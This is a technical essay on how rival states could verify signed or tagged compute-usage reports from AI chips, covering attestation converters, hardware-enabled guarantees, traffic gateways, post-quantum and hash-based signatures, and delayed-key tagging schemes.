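A device that checks a tag can go further and sign the report, so that T needs no special equipment. Intel's SGX processors work this way. Ménétrey and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A distant verifier sends a nonce to an enclave, a protected program on the processor.
2. The enclave prepares a report about itself, with a MAC that another program on the same processor can check.
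3. That program, the quoting enclave, checks the MAC and signs the report with a private key specific to the device.
4. The verifier checks the signature, originally through a service run by Intel. A newer version uses ECDSA signatures and lets other organisations run the service.

The quoting enclave can compute the MACs it checks, so a dishonest one could forge a report from any program on its processor. Outsiders accept its signature because they trust Intel to have written it properly. Its code is not public, though researchers have formally analysed the attestation process. A rival state would probably want to read the code of a similar converter before relying on it.

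A converter for AI chips could be a separate device in the data centre that holds a master key for all 100,000 chips there. It would need a signature scheme that still works, such as one built from hash functions if quantum computers had broken the others. Without such a scheme, its output would be no more convincing to T than the original tag. But if the chips could make only tags, replacing one converter would cost far less than replacing the chips.

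Sandia's successors in warhead monitoring designed the Red Box, a converter that has to satisfy both host and inspector. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes how it collects data from a group of sensors, uses secret and public keys to verify that the data come from authentic equipment, then signs the data and sends them to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything too sensitive to share, and forwards the rest to the inspector. The design also lets the parties add and remove sensors.

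The host must be able to review the report and remove entries without invalidating the signature. One way is to hash each entry separately, along with a random number, and have the box sign the list of hashes. The host can then delete an entry but leave its hash in place, so the monitoring party can still check the signature and see that an entry is missing. For an AI chip, the host could remove the name of a company that rented it and leave the hours of training.

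T could check the signed data as well, but it would have to be sure that neither side had a copy of the box's private key or the sensors' secret keys. If the inspector had a sensor's key, it could try to feed the box false readings, and the box would sign them. The box would also have to be on H's territory, where H would have time to attack it. Attackers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) notes.

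### An inspector that proves it could not forge

The inspector can build a converter without H's help. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, showed how the recipient of a deniable message can use attested hardware to convince outsiders of what the sender wrote. The usual argument for deniability is that the recipient could have made the tag. The recipient defeats that argument by demonstrating that it had no opportunity to do so:

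1. The recipient runs its messaging software in an enclave that never releases the shared key and never makes a tag in the sender's name.
2. When a message arrives, the enclave checks the tag.
3. The processor signs an attestation that identifies the software by its hash and states which message it accepted.
4. An outsider reads the software's code, checks that its hash matches the attestation, and concludes that only the sender could have made the tag.

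The sender's software works normally throughout, so the sender cannot notice. Gunn and colleagues demonstrated the method on the protocol that Signal uses.

This is a threat to a politician. *Breaking and repairing deniable messaging using remote attestation* (2018), a poster by the same three researchers, points out that the public can verify a leaked message of this kind without trusting whoever leaked it. An honest inspector can use the method to make tagged reports count as evidence. It can collect attested reports for years and present them to T when it needs support.

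The inspector has to plan for this from the beginning. When two people exchange messages, they negotiate a fresh key with public-key cryptography, so the enclave can create its half of the secret itself. But a chip that can compute only MACs gets its key at the factory, so T has to believe that the key went straight from there into the enclave and nowhere else. If an employee of the inspector carried the key, T could not rule out a second copy.

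The enclave is also on the inspector's own premises, so the inspector could try to open its processor, just as H could try to open the chips it hosts, using the same kind of laboratory. If the inspector extracted the attestation key, it could sign a statement that an enclave had accepted a report of 90,000 hours when no enclave had run. T could reduce this risk by keeping the processor in its own building and letting the inspector use it over a network, but then T might as well hold the key itself.

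A host that accepted tagged reports because it could deny them should not count on that protection. According to the researchers' project page at Aalto University, attested hardware has changed the assumptions behind deniable protocols. The researchers also designed defences. Those that use cryptography alone work against some adversaries, while those that use protected hardware can block the attack completely.

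### Hardware as the neutral party

In all these designs, somebody has to trust hardware that another party controls. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want to make hardware that every state can trust. Ideally, a third party would carry out inspections and share only its main conclusions, but they think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would authorize to do this. They propose that the security processor attached to each AI chip should "act as a trusted third party" instead.

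The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims about the chip. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it.

These devices could reveal less than an ordinary signed report. They could combine data from many chips to certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without giving the actual amount. This would suit a host that wants to prove to T that it complied without publishing its training figures.

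Petrie and colleagues require that the design be open for anyone to audit, that the enclosure withstand attacks by states, and that all the parties be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain. An open design does not show that a particular device follows it. T would also need reason to believe that nobody altered the device during manufacture or recorded its private key.

Control of the software matters just as much. One proposal is that devices could be required to install an update regularly, for instance every three months, or stop the AI chip from working. Whoever can approve an update could make the device miscount hours and sign the result, and so would have the arbiter's power to deceive T. That party could also shut down H's data centres by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues would let a quorum of states set the rules that the devices enforce. A similar quorum could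 approve updates, so that neither bloc could change the software alone, but each might then be able to veto a repair that the other needed.

States would therefore still need an institution, even with the hardware. They would have to agree on who audits the design, who watches the factory and who approves the software. That may be easier than agreeing on an arbiter for every report, because much of the work happens in advance and experts from both sides can attend. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

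### Recording traffic without a shared processor

The most recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. It cites a survey from the same year, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might alter the silicon in ways that are very hard to see, or swap one part inside the package for another, and no software update can repair such changes.

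Their system records all data that enter or leave a data centre, instead of asking the chips what they have done. It works roughly as follows:

1. A gateway device intercepts every connection between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It rewrites details in which the host could hide messages, such as certain numbers in the header of each packet and the exact time of sending. The two sides generate the replacement numbers jointly by a coin-flip protocol, so that neither can choose them.
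3. It hashes the contents and sends the inspector the hashes, but not the data.
4. The optical fibre to the inspector passes through a passive splitter, which sends part of the light to the host. The host can check that the hashes are correct and that nothing else is leaving.
5. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The host supplies the original data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspector.

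Each side can rely on its own equipment and on the physics of the splitter, so neither has to trust a component that only the other side has examined. The same is true of Simmons's channels in series.

The inspector can check a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector tests k, it will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 tests, it has a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of tests needed does not depend on the amount of traffic.

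Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for two parties, but it also helps T. Hashing requires no secret key, so T can hash any data H hands over and check the result against the recorded hash. The inspector cannot invent data that match a hash it has already recorded. T still needs to know that the gateway produced that hash. H and the inspector each have a copy of the list of hashes, and if the copies differ, T cannot tell from the hashes which side changed its copy.

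The states can settle this while both sides still agree. At the end of each day, H and the inspector could each combine the day's hashes into one and send it to T. At 32 bytes a day, T would store less than 12 kilobytes a year. If one side refused or the two values differed, T would learn of the problem within a day, while inspectors could still examine the equipment. Neither side could later replace a record without T noticing.

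This evidence is about something different from a report of 90,000 hours. The gateway makes it hard for H to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre through the monitored cables, but does not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues focus on data centres that serve AI models to customers. They assume that someone physically monitors the building for other connections, and they do not cover undeclared data centres. H must store all the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

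The secure facility is a further difficulty. It has to check the data by repeating the original computations and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues leave that task to other researchers and note that exact repetition is itself a problem. They describe the facility as a cluster that the inspector trusts. Before accepting its findings, T would have to trust the facility too, or send its own experts to help run it.

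## Can a chip make publicly checkable reports if today's public-key cryptography fails?

States would have less need of arbiters, converters and gateways if every chip could sign its own reports with signatures nobody could forge. Today's data-centre GPUs already sign reports, but anyone with a large quantum computer could forge the kinds of signature in common use. Replacements exist, and some need only a hash function, which a chip that computes HMAC tags already has.

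### What a quantum computer would break

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the primes by taking the powers of a number, dividing each by N, and finding the period after which the remainders repeat. For N = 15, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. For a 2,048-bit N, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

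A variant of Shor's algorithm solves the problem that protects discrete-logarithm keys, which is recovering x from g^x. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on a version of the same problem, so an attacker who could run the algorithm could compute a chip's private key from its public key.

With a MAC, an attacker has no public key to start from, and nobody knows of a similar pattern in HMAC. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches 2ⁿ possible keys in about 2^(n/2) steps. For a 128-bit key that means 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take over 500,000 years at a million steps a second. A hundred machines sharing the search would finish only ten times sooner. A 256-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ steps.

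Slides by Regenscheid (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise describe the effect on symmetric-key cryptography as much smaller. NIST believes its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum categories, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

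A signature from a broken scheme is weaker evidence than a shared-key tag. Only the chip and the inspector, I, can make the tag, but anyone with a quantum computer, including H, could forge the signature. An attacker who broke the manufacturer's root key could also certify any number of chips that don't exist.

### How large a computer, and how soon?

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. That was nearly 20 times fewer qubits than an earlier estimate. They withheld the details of the attack but published a zero-knowledge proof that it needs the stated resources. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that an openly published construction with comparable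 resource requirements for one main step followed in June.

Estimates for RSA have fallen too. *Brace for impact* (2025) traces the number of qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit key from below one million to below 100,000. Two other papers assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses neutral atoms, and the table shows its figures for one version of the attack. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a superconducting design that suppresses one kind of error.

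| Hardware | 256-bit elliptic curve | RSA with 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary superconducting qubits | Under 500,000 qubits, minutes | – |
| Neutral atoms | About 19,000 to 26,000 qubits | About 67,000 to 102,000 qubits |
| Cat qubits | At most 30,000 qubits, 1 hour | 22,593 qubits, 3.14 days |

These are designs for machines that nobody has built. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, current devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Qubit counts for different hardware are hard to compare because a design with fewer qubits usually takes longer. Even a slow attack could threaten chip reports, because a chip may use the same public key for years and an attacker could spend months breaking it.

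Governments have set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography without knowing when such a computer will arrive. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, told US civilian agencies that one might appear in the coming decade. NIST (2026) published its final transition report on 27 October. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* gives the British dates, Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* gives the European dates, and Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the rule for US national security systems.

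| Who must switch | Deadline | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | January 2027 | All new purchases |
| US civilian agencies | End of 2030 | Key exchange in the most sensitive systems |
| US civilian agencies | End of 2031 | Signatures in the most sensitive systems |
| US civilian agencies | 2035 | Remaining systems |
| Large British organisations | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | First a plan, then urgent systems, then everything |
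| European Union members | 2030 | Critical infrastructure |

None of these deadlines binds China, so a treaty between rivals would need to name its own algorithms and dates.

### Which chips are ready?

Under the official plans, the hardware that signs reports still has to move to post-quantum cryptography. Vought writes that device attestation, often rooted in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, must move to post-quantum algorithms, or attackers could impersonate devices. British organisations must include any long-lived hardware roots of trust in their plans. A root of trust is the part of a device that the rest of the system relies on without checking, and its code or keys may be fixed in silicon.

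A company's general timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography is little help in judging a particular chip. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish the move by 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. The same article quotes Gregory Carpenter, a security consultant, who thinks several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than actual work.

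If today's public-key cryptography fails, the chip needs a new kind of report key, and each certificate above that key needs a new signature. If the maker replaced only the key that signs reports, an attacker could still forge the certificates. NVIDIA's published commands for its networking devices, for example, list elliptic-curve keys, which would need replacing. Negotiators should therefore ask for a sample report and examine every signature it depends on.

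The chip also needs a new way to check its own software. Babbush and colleagues point out that elliptic curves authenticate firmware updates and the software a device loads at start-up. With a quantum computer, H could sign altered firmware in the manufacturer's name and make the chip report 10,000 hours instead of 90,000. Neither a tag nor a post-quantum signature on the report would alone prevent this. The chip could derive its report key from a fused secret and a hash of its firmware, much as Nvidia's GPUs derive their attestation keys. Altered firmware would then produce a different key, so its reports would fail the inspector's check.

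### If lattices survive, and if they don't

If quantum computers break only RSA and elliptic curves, the simplest replacement is ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems. Regenscheid gives a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version.

Somebody may later find a fast way to solve the lattice problems too. Vought describes a hybrid in which a device attaches one traditional and one post-quantum signature, and the verifier requires both to be valid. A chip could instead combine ML-DSA with a hash-based signature, so that a forger would have to break both.

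Signatures built from hash functions are the more cautious choice because the chip relies on hash functions anyway. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) states that the security of these signatures depends only on the hash function, and that cryptographers believe large quantum computers will not break hash functions.

### A signature made only of hashes

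Leslie Lamport described a scheme in 1979 that can sign a single message. With SHA-256 as the hash function, it works as follows:

1. The chip picks 256 pairs of random 32-byte numbers. These 512 numbers are its private key and take up 16,384 bytes.
2. It hashes each number and publishes the 512 hashes in order. They are its public key, also 16,384 bytes.
3. To sign a report, it computes the report's 256-bit hash. For each bit it reveals one number from the matching pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The 256 revealed numbers are the signature, 8,192 bytes in all.
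4. T hashes the report and each revealed number, then compares the results with the public key.

Suppose the chip signs a report of 10,000 hours and the inspector wants to change it to 90,000. The new report's hash typically differs from the original's in about 128 of its 256 bits. For each of those bits, the inspector needs a number that the chip did not reveal. The inspector has only the hash of that number and would have to work out the number from it.

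The chip must not use the key again. After two signatures on unrelated reports, it has revealed both numbers in about half the pairs. After five, only about 16 pairs still have a secret number. A forger could then write "90,000 hours" and vary an unimportant field until the report's hash required only revealed numbers, which would take around 65,000 attempts.

Ralph Merkle found a way to publish many one-time keys at once. The chip generates, say, 1,024 of them and hashes each public key. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one 32-byte hash remains. This hash, the root of the tree, is the chip's public key. Each report uses a fresh one-time key and includes the ten neighbouring hashes (320 bytes) that T needs to recompute the root. At one report a month, 1,024 keys last 85 years.

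The signature can also be much smaller than Lamport's. In a method named after Robert Winternitz, the chip divides the report's hash into 64 digits from 0 to 15. For each digit, it takes a secret number, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the last result. To sign the digit 9, it reveals the result after nine hashes, and T checks that hashing this result six more times gives the published value.

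Anyone could turn the 9 into a 12 by hashing three more times. To prevent this, the chip also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises, so a forger would have to reverse a hash to lower the checksum. The checksum adds three digits, making 67 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 2,144 bytes. The path through the tree brings the signature to about 2.5 kilobytes.

### Keeping count on hostile territory

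The standardised schemes LMS and XMSS combine one-time keys with Merkle trees in this way. They are called stateful because the signer must remember which keys it has used. Cooper and colleagues warn that if a chip signs two messages with the same one-time key, an attacker can feasibly forge signatures on any message.

This is a serious problem for a chip that H holds, because H could cut the power just before the chip records that it has used a key, or restore an old copy of the chip's memory. H might even want the chip to reuse a key, because H could then point to the two signatures and claim that the inspector had used them to forge the report of 90,000 hours.

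An agreement could assign one key to each month, in order, and allow one report per key. Two different reports signed with the same key would then be visible evidence of a fault or tampering. States could still accept the report that T had recorded before the second signature existed.

In *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, NIST says it considers stateful schemes unsuitable for general use. Its rules require signing in hardware that never releases the secret keys, even in encrypted form. According to wolfSSL's *Special Rules for LMS and XMSS*, NIST also requires at least the third level of physical security in its standard for cryptographic modules. Cooper and colleagues recommend these schemes for long-lived equipment whose algorithm would be hard to change later. Their example is firmware for small devices, which the manufacturer signs in a controlled place and the device only checks. Chip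 reports would instead be signed in H's building.

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies SLH-DSA, which doesn't need a counter. The smallest version has seven layers of Merkle trees with 512 one-time keys in each tree. Keys in one layer sign the roots of trees in the layer below, so the bottom layer has 2⁶³ keys. Each of these has a group of 14 smaller trees that can safely sign a few reports instead of just one. The chip uses a hash to choose a group for each report, and there are so many groups that it is extremely unlikely to choose the same one often enough to help a forger.

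The signature contains 491 numbers of 16 bytes each:

- 182 from the 14 smaller trees;
- 245 from the seven one-time signatures;
- 63 that lead up through the layers;
- one random number.

That makes 7,856 bytes, the size that Quarkslab lists for this version. The largest version has signatures of 49,856 bytes.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Must the chip keep count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport, one report | 16,384 bytes | 8,192 bytes | Yes, it can sign only once |
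| Merkle tree with 1,024 keys | 32 bytes | About 2.5 kilobytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | No |

The smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 2.2 million hash calls to produce, according to slides by NIST. A slow controller computing 100,000 hashes a second would need 22 seconds to sign, which is acceptable for a monthly report. The signatures from 100,000 chips would total less than 800 megabytes a month.

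NIST also plans versions with smaller signatures for keys that sign at most 2²⁴ times, and published a draft in April 2026. It intends them for certificates, software and firmware. That limit would be enough for a chip, which could sign once a minute for about 32 years.

States can also do without the manufacturer's certificates. Observers at the factory could collect the public keys of 100,000 chips, arrange them in a Merkle tree, and give every government the 32-byte root. A chip would then prove that its key was in the tree by supplying 17 hashes. T could accept the key without any other signature, but would still have to trust the observers.

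### Chips already in service

New firmware could add hash-based signatures to many existing chips, provided the firmware can generate a key, keep it secret and control what leaves the chip. Other states would then need evidence that the new public key belongs to the chip. Today the chip can provide this by signing the new key with its old elliptic-curve key. Once quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve signatures, that signature will prove nothing unless states have a reliable record that it was made before forgery became possible.

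In a mailing-list message, Martinson (1993) quotes another participant's suggestion that timestamps could separate signatures made before a key's compromise from those made afterwards. If states exchange hashes of today's signed reports, those reports can remain good evidence after quantum computers arrive. A report without such a record would become suspect, whatever its stated date.

Some chips may offer no way to add a signature. For example, a fixed circuit might accept a message and return an HMAC tag but have no way to release selected secrets. Vought tells agencies to prioritize replacing systems that cannot support the new cryptography. A state that had bought 100,000 such chips might prefer to keep them and find another use for their tags.

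### Tags with a key that nobody else has yet

If the chip can keep a secret from the inspector and release it later, its tags can convince T. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes how to do this for broadcasts to receivers that distrust each other. The broadcaster tags its messages with a key that no receiver has, waits until the messages have arrived, then publishes the key.

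The keys form a chain. The chip picks the last key, K₁₂₀, at random and computes the others backwards with a one-way function F, so that K₁₁₉ = F(K₁₂₀), K₁₁₈ = F(K₁₁₉) and so on down to K₀. At the factory, it gives K₀ to every state. Anyone who later receives K₃ can apply F three times and check that the result is K₀, but nobody can compute K₄ from K₃. For the tags, the chip derives a separate key, K′₃, from K₃.

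Suppose the chip changes keys every 30 days, so that it uses K₃ from day 90 to day 119, and releases each key two periods after the period in which it used it. A report of 90,000 hours might then have this history:

1. On day 119 the chip sends the report M with the tag t = MAC(K′₃, M). The inspector cannot check the tag yet.
2. On day 120 the inspector sends T a hash of M and t together, and T records the date.
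3. On day 150 the chip releases K₃. Everyone checks it against K₀, derives K′₃ and finds that the tag matches.
4. On day 200 the inspector accuses H and gives M and t to T. They match the hash that T recorded on day 120.

Only the chip had K₃ on day 120, so only the chip could have made the tag. An inspector who invents a report after day 150 can compute a valid tag but has no earlier record of the report. The hash must cover both M and t, because with some MACs, someone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same tag.

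Perrig and colleagues state that TESLA alone does not provide non-repudiation. A receiver knows when a message arrived but cannot prove it to others, and anyone can forge an old message once its key is released. T's record supplies that proof. Without a record, releasing the keys destroys the messages' value as evidence. Beck and colleagues (2023) discuss proposals for email providers to publish their old signing keys so that nobody can use a stolen message as proof of what its author wrote.

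A fourth state, U, would have to trust T's record or keep its own. A public timestamp is better. Martinson describes a service that combined many documents into one hash and printed it in the Sunday New York Times. Nobody can later change every copy of a newspaper, and the method needs no signature that a quantum computer might break. The states could combine the reports of 100,000 chips in the same way, and each report would need only 17 further hashes, or 544 bytes, to show that it was included in the printed hash.

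Timestamping services can also link their stamps by including the hash of the previous stamp in each new one, as Krzywiecki, Kubiak and Kutyłowski describe. A service could then insert a backdated report only by changing every later stamp, and anyone who had kept one of those stamps would notice.

### Clocks, delays and stolen keys

T must be sure that a report arrived before the chip released its key. Perrig and colleagues have the receiver assume that the sender's clock is as far ahead as it could be. If T knows that the chip's clock is at most one day fast, a report that arrives on day 120 is safe, since the chip's clock reads day 121 at the latest. A report that arrives on day 149 is unsafe because the chip's clock may already have reached day 150, when it releases the key. Perrig and colleagues call this timing check by far the most delicate point in the security of an implementation.

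H might defeat this scheme by tampering with the chip's clock. If the clock runs 30 days fast, the chip releases K₃ on day 120. H can then hold back the genuine report, forge one that states 10,000 hours, tag it with the released key and deliver it on day 125. T accepts the forged report because T believes K₃ is still secret.

The chip could wait for a message from T instead of relying on a clock. At the factory, T would choose 120 secret numbers and load their hashes into the chip. Each month T would record the report and then send one of the numbers, and the chip would release its key only after checking the number against its stored hash. H could still give T a false report, but the report's tag would fail verification once the chip released the key, and H could not replace the report T had recorded. T would have to respond every month, and if it stopped, nobody could check later reports.

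H can also hold back a true report until the key is public. Perrig and colleagues point out that a long delay makes receivers reject authentic messages but never accept false ones. That suits a broadcaster, which wants its messages accepted, but a host that has broken the agreement would want a report of 90,000 hours rejected. The agreement would therefore have to treat a late report as a reason for an inspection, though lateness alone cannot prove a violation because some chips will break down.

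None of this helps if the inspector, the manufacturer or H has a copy of K₁₂₀, because anyone with K₁₂₀ can compute the whole chain and tag a false report on time. The chip should generate the chain itself and release only K₀.

A chip that can run TESLA can usually make a Lamport signature too, since both require computing hashes and releasing secrets. The signature is better evidence because T can check it immediately, without a clock. TESLA's advantage is its small size. Perrig and colleagues designed it for streams of many messages, when they estimated that symmetric cryptography was 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than public-key cryptography. The smaller size might matter for a sensor that sends readings every second, but it hardly matters for a monthly report.

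### Recording every report on arrival

If the chips have only an ordinary tag, made with a key that the inspector holds, the states can still send every report to all parties as soon as it leaves the chip. The inspector then can't invent a report months later to support an accusation. H sees any disputed report at once, while it can still ask for an inspection, and neither side can later change what it said at the time.

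Even with a shared record, the inspector can forge a report on the day it is recorded. The inspector can write "90,000 hours", compute the tag and enter the report before anyone else does. The record shows what the inspector claimed and when, but not whether the chip sent the report.

H can close this gap by delivering the reports itself. Each month H would gather all its chips' reports, sign the whole collection with SLH-DSA on a government computer, and send it to every state. The inspector could not add a false report because it could not forge H's signature, and H could not write a favourable one because it would not know the chip's key. T would hold a hash of each month's key from the start, and the inspector would reveal the key after the delivery. A report with H's signature and a valid tag must then have come from the chip, unless H and the inspector had worked together or H had extracted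 the key.

This works much like Simmons's layers of signatures, with a tag replacing one of the signatures. But H has to cooperate. A host that has violated the agreement will not sign a report showing 90,000 hours, so the inspector will have a missing report instead of a disputed one.

### When is the loss unavoidable?

Signatures that outsiders can check are possible as long as any secure MAC exists. Secure MACs require one-way functions, and in 1990 John Rompel proved that any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme. If mathematicians found a way to reverse every hash function, MAC tags and signatures would both fail.

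For a new chip, using a tag is therefore a design choice. A designer may choose tags to save a few kilobytes of data or some development time, or because the chip has no safe place to count used keys. But SLH-DSA doesn't need that count, and the extra data are small compared with what a data centre handles every second. States might also choose deniable reports to stop a rival from publishing them. In a one-line note, Vought advises US civilian agencies to avoid symmetric-key protocols as well, so a chip designed only for tags would be awkward to sell to them.

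Chips already in service can lose the ability to make publicly checkable reports. If a circuit can only return tags, the inspector holds its key, and H refuses to sign what it delivers, no calculation can show T whether the circuit or the inspector made a report. States could still replace the chips or attach converters to them. The loss would result from an earlier decision to buy chips that could not change their algorithm or to let the inspector keep the keys.
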